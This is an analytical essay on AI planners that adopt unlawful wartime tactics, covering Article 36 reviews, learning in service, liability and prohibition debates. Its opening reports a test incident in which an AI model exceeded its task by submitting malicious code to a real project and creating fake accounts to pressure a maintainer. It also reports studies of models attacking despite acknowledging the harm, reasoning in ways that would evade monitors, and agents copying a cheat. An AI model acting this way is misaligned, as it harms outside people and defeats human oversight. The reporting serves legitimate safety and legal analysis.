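The clearest evidence that a model can state a rule without following it comes from an accident during a test that AISI ran in July 2026. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

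UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. A test for forbidden tactics needs, among other things, a person outside the contest and a way to exploit that person, and this exercise happened to contain both.

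In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the episode offline. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code, and they edited the summary of earlier work that it relies on when a task outgrows its memory. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was using the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

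With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its attack rate did not fall, and even with 16 edits it still attacked in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. It usually stopped only when they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Information about the target changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a direct order changed its actions most of the time. This is a bad sign for compliance with the law of armed conflict, which depends heavily on status. A soldier who learns that a man is a civilian should not need a separate order to leave him alone. If a planner does need one, its operators must forbid each tactic by name, which they cannot do for tactics that nobody has foreseen.

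Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

These results are hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *WARBENCH* that models mainly fail to notice the law. The length of the work may explain the difference. In *WARBENCH* a model wrote one plan, while Mythos 5 was deep into a difficult task and had already tried other approaches. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training for good conduct carries over less well to such tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to confirm it. They tested only hacking exercises, but planning a campaign is more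 like a long and frustrating task than like answering direct questions.

The gap may even be useful. If a model judges a plan more soundly when it is not carrying the plan out, an army could have a separate copy review every plan. The copy would need its facts from a source other than the planner, because Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer to the separate question too when it was given the planner's own summary with few edits.

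### Reading a system's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can read it. Reading this reasoning helped Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the results of the 100 hacking scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason it gave.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
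|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

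GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both committed no violations, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more skilled. A tester who only counted violations would miss this difference. The true violation rates may also be above zero. If each model had 300 runs, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1%, and only for scenarios of this kind. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test, so newer models' better scores may not mean better conduct in service.

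Written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. It argued, for example, that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas careless reasoning would presumably produce mistakes in both directions. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours finishing the task, though their evidence for that cause is indirect.

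An AI military planner could make similar mistakes about whether a hospital has been evacuated or whether the people on a bus are really soldiers. An officer reading its reasoning would find a plan that looks lawful, because it starts from the false premise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded, about a separate incident, that its monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, since the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to check the facts as well as the argument, and count how many of the mistakes make a plan look lawful and how many make it look unlawful.

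Searching a model's reasoning for thoughts about harm would often find nothing. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

A learned steering controller produces no written reasoning, but researchers can record the activity of its artificial neurons and train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in it. For example, a probe might learn to tell whether the network has detected civilians nearby. If a vehicle's choice of parking place changes when researchers alter that pattern, the vehicle may be using the civilians as cover. But people have to choose what the probe looks for and supply labelled examples of it, which they can't do for a tactic that nobody has foreseen.

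## Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A lawyer reviews the system using test results, which may be incomplete. The review must consider the Protocol's prohibitions, including those on perfidy, misuse of emblems, shielding and hostage-taking, and any other international law that binds the state. Article 36 therefore covers all three bans, but states developed their review procedures for weapons whose tactics people choose.

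### Who carries out reviews

The duty binds states that have joined the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether it binds other states. Boulanin (2015) writes that it arguably applies to every state in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*. The legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja concluded in 2018 that it had not become customary law.

Many states party to the Protocol seem to ignore the duty. Boulanin reported in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. The British organisation Article 36 (2016) counted six states that had outlined their procedures in international talks on autonomous weapons. Australia submitted a paper on its own process to those talks in 2018 (listed by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the results.

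In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence think tank, carry out the reviews on behalf of the Ministry of Defence's central legal service. The ministry's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) notes that Article 36 prescribes no method or format, so other states may conduct their reviews differently.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews its weapons and began doing so before other states had signed the treaty. Military lawyers in each service work with the Pentagon's Law of War Working Group to keep their reviews consistent.

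### From submission to verdict

Boulanin divides a typical review into three steps. The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts the weapon or the way the army means to use it. If not, the reviewer turns to the general rules against unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons, and widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. For autonomous weapons, Boulanin adds the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, on proportionality and on precautions. If no rule applies, the reviewer considers the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", two phrases from an old treaty clause whose legal force lawyers dispute.

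The manufacturer and the future users supply the evidence, and experts in law, medicine, engineering and military operations examine it. The experts may also order their own tests. Practitioners recommend starting the review early, when changes are still cheap, and repeating it at the main decision points of a purchase.

Besides accepting or rejecting a weapon, a reviewer can attach the restrictions, conditions and recommendations mentioned in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). An army can write these into its rules of engagement and training. A reviewer who rejects a weapon can also list the corrections that would allow it to pass a later review. The invented convoy planner might be approved on condition that its trucks carry no medical transponders and that a runtime monitor checks the medical register before any truck displays an emblem.

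The convoy planner might never be reviewed, though, because it doesn't fire weapons or select targets. Under the definition Boulanin cites, equipment that is not a weapon counts as a means of warfare if it affects a force's offensive capability. A surveillance system is included if its data are used for targeting, while equipment with civilian uses is generally included only if it contributes directly to fighting. Software that plans routes for supply trucks could easily fall outside this definition, although it can misuse an emblem just as an armed drone can.

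*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That definition would cover a planner that positions armed drones around a stranded bus but would still leave out the convoy planner. The word "method" in Article 36 may be a better way to include both, since a way of fighting need not involve a weapon.

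### The American directive on autonomy

American autonomous weapons also face a policy review under Pentagon Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the original 2012 version neither banned such weapons nor required a human "in the loop". Developers had to take each weapon through a demanding review by senior officials unless it was exempt. Cyber weapons were exempt, so an autonomous network defender that might pose as the Red Cross would probably not have needed this review.

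The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced that version in January 2023. The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The directive's guidelines aim to make failures less likely and less harmful. But if an autonomous system feigns surrender and then strikes its intended target, an engineer looking for failures might record the attack as a success.

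The 2023 text still seems to be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, listed it as the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

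Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review process.

### Normal use and misuse

Reviewers generally examine only a weapon's normal or expected use. States need not foresee every misuse, according to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, because "almost any weapon can be misused in ways that would be prohibited" (quoted in Boulanin). A soldier can hide a rifle behind a white flag, but no reviewer would reject the rifle for that reason. The army relies on training, orders and courts martial to restrain the soldier.

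Perfidy has therefore looked like a matter of discipline rather than weapons review, which makes sense when the user chooses the tactic. When the system's own planner chooses it, the product the army is buying includes part of the method of warfare. Boulanin makes a similar point about target recognition. A person decides whether to aim a rifle at a lawful target, whereas the lawful use of an automated weapon depends mainly on how well the system itself follows the rules.

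"Expected use" becomes ambiguous when a system learns its own tactics. Suppose officers bought the convoy planner expecting it to use decoys, but its trained policy chooses false red crosses on almost every trip. If "expected use" means what the officers expected, the red crosses are a misuse, though it is hard to name anyone who misused the planner. If it means what the system will predictably do, they are its normal use. The second reading better fits the purpose of the exception for misuse, because a reviewer cannot inspect the future decisions of every soldier who will carry a rifle but can at least test the planner's policy.

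Rare tactics are harder to classify. Few people would call a false surrender in one mission out of 10,000 a normal use, yet at that rate a busy army could expect dozens a year. Frequency alone cannot settle the matter, since an army that issues 100,000 rifles can also predict that somebody will commit a crime with one. The more useful difference is that engineers can change the planner's behaviour by redesigning it, whereas redesigning a rifle would not change its owner's willingness to commit a crime.

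### Whether a discovered tactic is a new method

Article 36 applies to new methods of warfare, which include tactics, as well as to new weapons. Boulanin reports general agreement that a change in a weapon's design or use should trigger a review if it might affect the weapon's capability and effects. The convoy planner's move from decoys to false markings changes how the army uses its trucks and raises their success rate from 60% to 90%. If staff officers had proposed the same change as standard practice, the army would have had to review it first, and it would be odd to exempt the change because a program proposed it.

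One objection is that Article 36 applies only to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, means or method of warfare, and nobody has done any of these with a tactic the system learned itself. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls on AI models, holds that a model becomes a weapon through intentional development, modification or deployment for military effect. By analogy, a tactic that no person intended would be an accident, not a method of warfare.

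But *The LLM Mirage* also proposes regulating systems by their foreseeable effects. A developer who trains a planner by trial and error can foresee that it may find unlawful tactics, even without knowing which. The objection also loses its force if operators learn that the planner is painting red crosses and leave it running, because they have then adopted the tactic.

The number of new tactics also poses a practical difficulty. Soldiers improvise constantly, and they don't need a legal review each time a patrol approaches a village from a new direction. A planner that drafts 1,000 plans a day might produce hundreds of such small variations. An army could send lawyers only the plans that an automatic check flags, for instance because they work less well against an enemy that ignores legal protection. If the check flagged 1% of the plans, the lawyers would have ten to read each day, but they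 would not see any unlawful plans that the check missed.

Reviewing a discovered tactic by itself also achieves little when the tactic is clearly unlawful, such as displaying false red crosses. The lawyer needs to decide whether the planner that found the tactic is still fit for service, and what else it might find. It therefore seems better to treat the discovery as a change in the weapon system that reopens its review. This fits existing practice on modified weapons and avoids a dispute about what counts as a "method" of warfare under Article 36.

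### Which rules the review should cover

Reviewers have traditionally left the rules on targeting to the commander who plans each attack. William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, argued in 2018 that when a machine takes over part of the commander's work, the reviewer should also ask whether the army can obey targeting law when it uses the technology as intended. Lauren Sanders and Damian Copeland proposed in 2020 that reviewers examine any function that engages the state's obligations under the law of armed conflict.

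The two formulas may give different results for perfidy. If targeting law means only distinction, proportionality and precautions, a planner can comply with all three while faking a surrender, because the soldiers who come forward to accept it are lawful targets and there may be no civilians nearby. A reviewer who added only those three rules to the usual checklist would find nothing wrong. The formula that Sanders and Copeland use is broad enough to include Article 37.

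A reviewer can't settle every targeting question in advance. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is nearby and how much the target matters at that moment. The ban on perfidy depends less on circumstances, because killing enemies after a false surrender is unlawful however valuable the attack would be. In this respect, it is better suited to advance review. The bans on using civilians as bait or shields fall between the two, since whether parking an armed truck near a block of flats counts as shielding may depend on the location.

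### The standard a machine must meet

A reviewer must also decide how reliably the system has to follow the applicable rules, and states have not agreed on a standard. For people who select targets, the Yugoslavia tribunal used "reasonable belief", while at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Some lawyers say that a machine should do at least as well as a trained human operator. Others would set the threshold according to how much a failure would affect compliance with the particular rule.

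Asking whether a belief was reasonable makes sense for mistakes of fact. A soldier who shoots a civilian may reasonably have taken him for a fighter. But a soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire has not misjudged anything, so his reasonable beliefs don't excuse him. A reviewer who tolerates some rate of honest targeting errors therefore has no ready reason to tolerate the same rate of perfidy. The reviewer would also find it difficult to compare the system with trained soldiers, because nobody knows how often soldiers feign surrender.

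Alan Schuller, the Marine Corps officer who invented "Surrender Bot", has proposed testing whether a learning weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, accepts the test as a minimum. If a weapon passes, she sees no need for human control during its use, and warns that such control might even worsen compliance. But she wants predictability to be "optimal" as well as reasonable, because designers can program many learning systems to make a chosen result as likely as possible.

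Suppose one version of a planner succeeds in 60% of missions and breaks the law in 1 in 10,000, while another succeeds in 58% and breaks it in 1 in 100,000. Both might count as reasonably predictable, but Hua's standard seems to favour the second if it is feasible to use. Under that standard, the reviewer would also not have to treat the first version's violations as acceptable merely because they fall below a threshold.

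Hua's main example of an optimisation goal is reducing harm to civilians. A false surrender that kills only soldiers would not count against that goal, so a system could score perfectly on it and still commit perfidy. The goal would also have to account for damage to trust in surrender, which designers find much harder to measure.

The terms for human supervision are also unsettled. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase is precise enough for a reviewer to use as a pass-or-fail test.

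### Systems that learn in service

So far the reviewer has had a fixed system to examine. Some future weapons may keep learning after deployment, so the planner in use a few months after review would differ slightly from the one that passed. In 2023 two researchers in Australia explained why this makes review under Article 36 difficult.

Read literally, Article 36 calls for the whole assessment before anyone uses the weapon. The reviewer would have to anticipate every event that might change the system's behaviour, work out how its software would respond, and confirm that each resulting behaviour was lawful. The two researchers think this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. An enemy trying to surprise the planner can cause events that nobody could list in advance. Many AI systems also make decisions that cannot be explained in a way a lawyer could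 check.

Many lawyers favour the alternative of reviewing the system again from time to time. States that review weapons usually treat a significantly modified weapon as new, and the two researchers see no reason to treat a modification differently if the software made it rather than an engineer.

Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, but a periodic review may come too late to do so. If an army reviews the convoy planner every 30 days and the planner starts using false red crosses at the end of day 4, it can use them for 26 days before the next review. At ten convoys a day, that makes 260 trips.

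The researchers propose that each review cover both what the system does now and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. All of those behaviours must be lawful. If any would not be, the army can schedule the next review sooner or restrict what the system can learn.

This works well for behaviour that changes gradually. For example, an armed vehicle might pass its review while keeping 500 metres from clinics, with the reviewer's minimum set at 300 metres. If its learning software can reduce the distance by no more than 5 metres a day, the vehicle needs at least 40 days to reach the limit. A review every 30 days would therefore satisfy the condition on this point.

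The emblem ban has no such margin, so even one trip under false markings would be unlawful. A cap that let the convoy planner change how often it uses a tactic by one percentage point a day would allow false markings on 1% of trips after a day and 30% after a month. If the planner has access to paint and transponders, shortening the interval between reviews reduces the number of violations but can't prevent them all.

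The army would have to exclude false markings altogether, with a runtime monitor or by removing the equipment. In 2018 a Pentagon office similarly recommended building limits into adaptive systems early on, so that they could reach only "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors". The reviewer could then concentrate on the limits, which stay the same while the planner learns. This approach is promising for emblems, but less so for bait and hostage-taking, because the designer has no short rule for them to put in the monitor.

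### Optimisation and new behaviour

Learning in service would be useless if every small improvement required a new legal review. The two researchers therefore distinguish optimisation from the adoption of new behaviour. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets needs no new review if it learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, because it has become better at the same task. It needs one if it learns to attack closer to civilians than its original review assumed, even if it now hits more targets.

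The researchers count an improvement as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of behaviour that the law forbids, whereas an engineer might call both changes optimisation because they have the same goal. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or changes the kind of risk they face, requires a new review.

The convoy planner's switch from decoys to false red crosses is an optimisation by the engineer's definition, because the goal is still to get the trucks across the road and the success rate rises by half. But it is clearly new behaviour under the legal condition, because it replaces a lawful ruse with an unlawful act.

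The risk to civilians is harder to see. The convoy may hurt nobody in its path, and the patients who suffer later are in other vehicles. A monitor that counted civilian casualties on the planner's own missions would record no increase and might classify the change as an optimisation. The test therefore has to cover forbidden behaviour in general, as the researchers' legal condition does, and not just casualties.

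An army should also compare each new version of the planner with the one that a lawyer last examined, rather than only with its immediate predecessor. The planner might first learn that white dummy trucks draw less fire than green ones, then that white supply trucks get through more often, then that a red panel on the door helps, and finally that the panel works best in the shape of a cross. Each step looks minor on its own, so an army that compares only successive versions could approve the whole series without a review.

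Watching the planner's performance would be a poor substitute. A planner that uses false markings on 1% of trips and decoys on the rest succeeds 60.3% of the time, compared with 60% for one that uses only decoys. An army would have to record more than 200,000 trips by each planner to detect that difference with reasonable confidence.

Boothby would accept learning that helps a weapon recognise civilians more reliably, but not learning that lets it loosen limits based on targeting law. Between these extremes, he wants tests of every possible learning outcome. Perfidy complicates a rule that lets a weapon learn only to be more careful, because a system that has learned to recognise ambulances more reliably has also learned which features make a vehicle look like an ambulance. If the same system can choose how its own trucks look, that knowledge could help it disguise them as ambulances.

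Distinguishing an optimisation from a change that needs legal review depends on someone or something noticing that the change is legally significant. An automatic check could catch some of these changes using a list of forbidden signals and comparisons against a lawless enemy. But if the check missed a legally significant new tactic, that tactic would count as an optimisation and no lawyer would look at it.

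### Checking during operation

Some lawyers would replace occasional reviews with continuous ones. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi (2021) describe a growing consensus in favour of "runtime verification". Under this approach, a state would certify a system for a limited set of situations and admit that the certificate was incomplete. Developers would then monitor the system in use and report to regulators, who could order corrections or a new evaluation. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen have discussed systems that report on their own learning, so that users know when they might need another legal review.

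*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock", which refuses any attack outside the mission plan, and a separate log that records who authorised each attack. The proposal does not replace the Article 36 review. The interlock could stop a drone that left its assigned area, and the log would help later investigators. But the interlock will permit an ambush beside injured civilians if a planner has written it into the mission plan and an officer has approved it.

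Continuous checking also requires people and computers that an army at war may not have. Lawyers and engineers need access to a vehicle that may be at the front, out of radio contact or destroyed. Even for a purely simulated check, if one computer needs three weeks to simulate 30,000 missions, an army would need 21 computers to test a planner that changed its behaviour every day.

Review is much harder when vehicles learn separately. If 200 vehicles each learn from their own battles, they become 200 different systems, and testing each one daily on the same scale would take 4,200 computers. Testing more systems also lets more faulty ones pass by chance. If each of the 200 planners caused a violation of the law in 1 mission in 10,000, about ten would still complete 30,000 test missions each without one.

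An army could avoid much of this by switching off learning in the vehicles. The vehicles would send their records to a base, where engineers would train one new version, test it, obtain a legal review and install it on every vehicle. Reviewers would then have one system to examine instead of 200. The vehicles would adapt more slowly, and an undetected fault would reach all of them on the same day, so the army would need a quick way to restore the previous version.

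Language-model planners may already work partly in this way, because companies usually train a new version and then distribute it. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An army should therefore at least know when a planner has changed, which a reviewer needs to know first. But the memorandum also orders procurement officials to bring in the most advanced models rapidly and from several vendors. If a new model arrives every few weeks, lawyers will have little time to review one before the next replaces it.

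A language-model planner that keeps notes on earlier missions can also change its behavior without a new version of the model. In Vaid's programming experiment, most agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat in a shared record copied it, although nobody had retrained them. An army would miss such a change if it reviewed only new versions of the model, so it would have to treat the notes as part of the weapon system and review them too.

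## Who answers for an unchosen tactic, and whether such systems should be allowed

Suppose the tests, the runtime monitor and the lawyers all fail to stop a planner from using a false red cross. The planner directs six armed, uncrewed vehicles fitted with display panels for convoy numbers. A lieutenant orders it to clear a crossroads held by an enemy platoon. The planner shows red crosses on the panels, the sentries let the vehicles approach, and the vehicles open fire and kill four sentries. Nobody on the lieutenant's side programmed the tactic, asked for it or knew about it.

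The sentries were lawful targets. If the vehicles had driven up unmarked and fired, nobody would have committed a crime, so a prosecutor who cannot prove treachery cannot bring an ordinary murder charge instead.

### The operator

The lieutenant gave the order that led to the deaths, but the war crime of treacherous killing requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust, and she did not know that the vehicles had invited any. The planner may have intended to win that trust, in the technical sense of intention that Ward and colleagues defined, because its plan relied on the sentries respecting the emblem. But a court cannot convict a planner, and it cannot convict the lieutenant by combining her order with the planner's intention.

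For wars between states, the Rome Statute has a separate crime of misusing the emblem with deadly results, and betrayal is not one of its elements. The prosecutor must show that the accused used the emblem for combat, knew or should have known that the law prohibits this, and knew that it could lead to death or serious injury. If the lieutenant saw the crosses on a video feed and let the vehicles drive on, this charge would be easier to prove than treachery. If she saw only six dots on a map, the charge would probably fail too, because she did not knowingly use an emblem.

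Now suppose she had read in a test report that the planner displayed a red cross in 3 of 1,000 simulated missions. She might then have been reckless, meaning that she knowingly took an unjustified risk. Under the Rome Statute's general rule, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the International Criminal Court have read that phrase as requiring virtual certainty, and a risk of 3 in 1,000 is far below that. The Yugoslavia tribunal was less strict about some crimes and accepted recklessness for wilful attacks on civilians. Even this standard would only partly help the prosecutor, because a person can be reckless about whether somebody dies, but it is hard to see how she could recklessly intend to betray someone.

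Small risks add up for whoever authorises many missions. If a planner uses a false emblem in 1 mission in 10,000, a lieutenant who launches one mission can reasonably expect no violation. A general who authorises 100,000 missions faces a 99.995% chance of at least one. His lawyer might again compare the planner to a rifle, but a court can try the soldier who misuses a rifle, and it has no one but the general to try for the planner's choice.

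### The commander

The lieutenant's colonel might be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. The Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but the doctrine still requires a crime by somebody else. If the lieutenant committed none and a planner cannot commit one, the colonel has failed to prevent something that was not legally a crime. His own army may still discipline him for neglecting his duties, but that is much less serious than a war crimes conviction.

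States disagree about how much control a commander must have over an autonomous weapon. Government experts from the parties to the CCW, the weapons treaty whose protocol lists forbidden booby-traps, debated this in Geneva in 2026. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the law required only care, a diligent commander would have done his duty whatever the system could do. Pakistan therefore wanted people to retain the capacity to put their judgements into effect. Singapore's delegate replied to a similar proposal that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

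The lieutenant and the colonel could both meet a standard of care by studying the manual and checking the map. Under a standard of capacity, it would also matter whether either could have seen the red crosses and stopped the vehicles. That standard would not supply the missing intent, but it would make it less likely that nobody knew what was happening.

### The developers

The developers knew more about the planner than the lieutenant did, but each may have done only innocent work. One engineer wrote the planner's scoring function, another built a simulated enemy that honours the red cross, and a third fitted the panels.

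Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must generally do so for the purpose of facilitating it. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only knowledge that the assistance would help the crime. Engineers who did not foresee the tactic had neither purpose nor knowledge. A war crime must also be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineers may have finished their work years before the war. These obstacles do not give them immunity, and in another United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks, a legal adviser to the observer group IHLYI argues that people who design, program or test such weapons may be responsible if their conduct meets the usual legal standards. An engineer who found the tactic in testing and kept it because the client wanted results would be much easier to prosecute.

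Civil claims against the manufacturer are also difficult. In the United States, a military contractor can often defeat a claim about a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. The last condition gives a company a reason to report a forbidden tactic it finds, but does not require it to look for one.

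### The state

The state is easier to hold responsible than any of these people. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". Members of the armed forces chose the planner and launched the vehicles, so the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The law of state responsibility generally requires fault only if the rule the state broke requires it.

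Article 37 requires fault, since perfidy includes an intent to betray, and the state can argue that nobody had that intent. The ban on improper use of the red cross has no such condition, so the state has breached it even if every officer acted in good faith. If the state is a party to the Protocol and never reviewed the planner, it has also breached Article 36.

The state's liability could depend on which disguise the planner happened to learn. If the panels had shown a white flag, the result might be different. Article 38 forbids any improper use of the red cross, but it only forbids states to "misuse deliberately" other protective signs, including the flag of truce. A state could argue that it had not misused the flag deliberately. If the planner had used the radio to offer surrender in ordinary words, without any recognised sign, probably only the ban on perfidy would apply.

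In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. The sentries' families would be compensated without having to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. But the payments would not deter an army that thought a crossroads was worth the money, so war torts would complement criminal law rather than replace it.

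### The second time

A week later, the lieutenant's unit knows what happened, and someone must decide whether to launch the planner again. The table shows how the likely criminal liability of whoever launches it depends on what they know.

| What the person knows | Treacherous killing | Deadly misuse of the red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and tests found nothing | Fails for lack of intent | Fails, because nobody knowingly used the emblem |
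| Tests found a small risk | Probably fails | Doubtful, because a small risk is not knowledge |
| The planner nearly always does it at guarded crossings | Strong | Strong |
| It is rare, but the person launches the planner hoping for it | Arguable, because the person wants the betrayal | Arguable for the same reason |

If the tactic is common, anyone who sends the planner to another guarded crossing knows what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The planner is then just that person's weapon, like a booby-trap with a known trigger. Command responsibility may also apply, because the colonel now has a subordinate who may be committing a crime by sending it.

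If the tactic is rare, the officer's responsibility depends largely on what the unit did between incidents. Removing the display panels might take only an afternoon, so an officer who leaves them in place gives a prosecutor evidence that he accepted, or even wanted, the next false emblem. An officer who has engineers retrain the planner has a better defence, even if the planner then switches to a false medical transponder code. That defence will be less convincing after a third disguise.

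An army can also delay the point at which it can be said to know about an unlawful tactic by not sharing reports between units. If 200 units use the same planner and never share reports, each can say it didn't know about the tactic the first time its own system used it. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), addressed this by requiring effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations. A commander who receives such a report can no longer say that he did not know.

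### When a state calls it an accident

A state benefits legally if its system's first use of a banned tactic is considered innocent, so a dishonest state has a reason to fake that innocence. It can choose a planner that tends to find tactics such as using a false emblem, decline to restrict it, and blame the learning process when somebody is killed, all without an engineer programming the tactic. White, Kwik and Velenczei anticipated this excuse in their work on deception between machines.

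Investigators would ask what the score rewarded, which versions failed earlier tests, who approved the means of displaying an emblem, and why the designers did not block it. They would also look at what the state did after the first incident, since a surprised state would probably stop using the planner until it found the cause.

Repeated incidents can also contradict a state's account. Suppose the state says that testing put the rate at 1 violation in 10,000 missions, but five occur in the first 2,000. At the stated rate, the chance of five or more is about two in a million. This would show that the stated rate is wrong for the system in use, which is enough reason to withdraw the system. It would not prove that anyone designed the tactic, because conditions in the war may have differed from those in the tests.

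The investigation depends on records. In the United Nations transcript, the British delegate says that "traceable" usually means being able to reconstruct an AI system's history, data and decision logic. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed adding a request that states keep operational logs so they can review how a weapon functioned. Investigators could use logs of the attack to find out when the red crosses appeared, but they would also need the training records to find out why.

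States may refuse to hand over these records. On the last day of the talks, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in the group's report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Military secrecy is a legitimate concern, but it would also protect a state that had designed the tactic. A trusted outside body could inspect the records without publishing them, if the state agreed.

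### Positions on prohibition and regulation

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to limit the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to forbid weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profiles represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, repeats the call for this ban.

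The ban on targeting people would have ruled out the attack on the sentries, whether or not anyone foresaw the use of the red crosses. The ban would not cover a planner that displays the emblem and leaves the shooting to human soldiers. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This restriction would protect a bus that carried troops and now carries civilians again, but it would not prevent an ambush of tanks that stop to help a bus full of injured people.

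A ban on unpredictable effects might not cover tactics that a system discovers for itself. The lieutenant expected her vehicles to kill enemy soldiers at the crossroads, and they did, so the effect of the attack was predictable even though the method was not. The ban would clearly cover the false red cross only if "effects" included the damage to the enemy's trust in the emblem, and the ICRC's paper connects the draft's corresponding clause with indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

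Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls for negotiations on a binding treaty. The attack on the sentries supports the argument for human control. If the lieutenant had had to approve the whole plan, including the panels, she would either have stopped it or known what she was approving. But if she had to approve 1,000 plans a day, she might well overlook a line about panels, and her signature would then make her look responsible for a tactic she had not chosen.

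Other states consider existing law sufficient. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among those opposed to new binding rules. Israel's delegate told the Geneva talks that the law should focus on the required legal outcome rather than on how people make the decision. This argument has some merit, because perfidy is already illegal and a second treaty forbidding it would add little. But the ban on perfidy depends partly on a state of mind. If the machine chose the method and nobody knew, the outcome can be exactly what the ban is meant to prevent without clearly breaching the ban.

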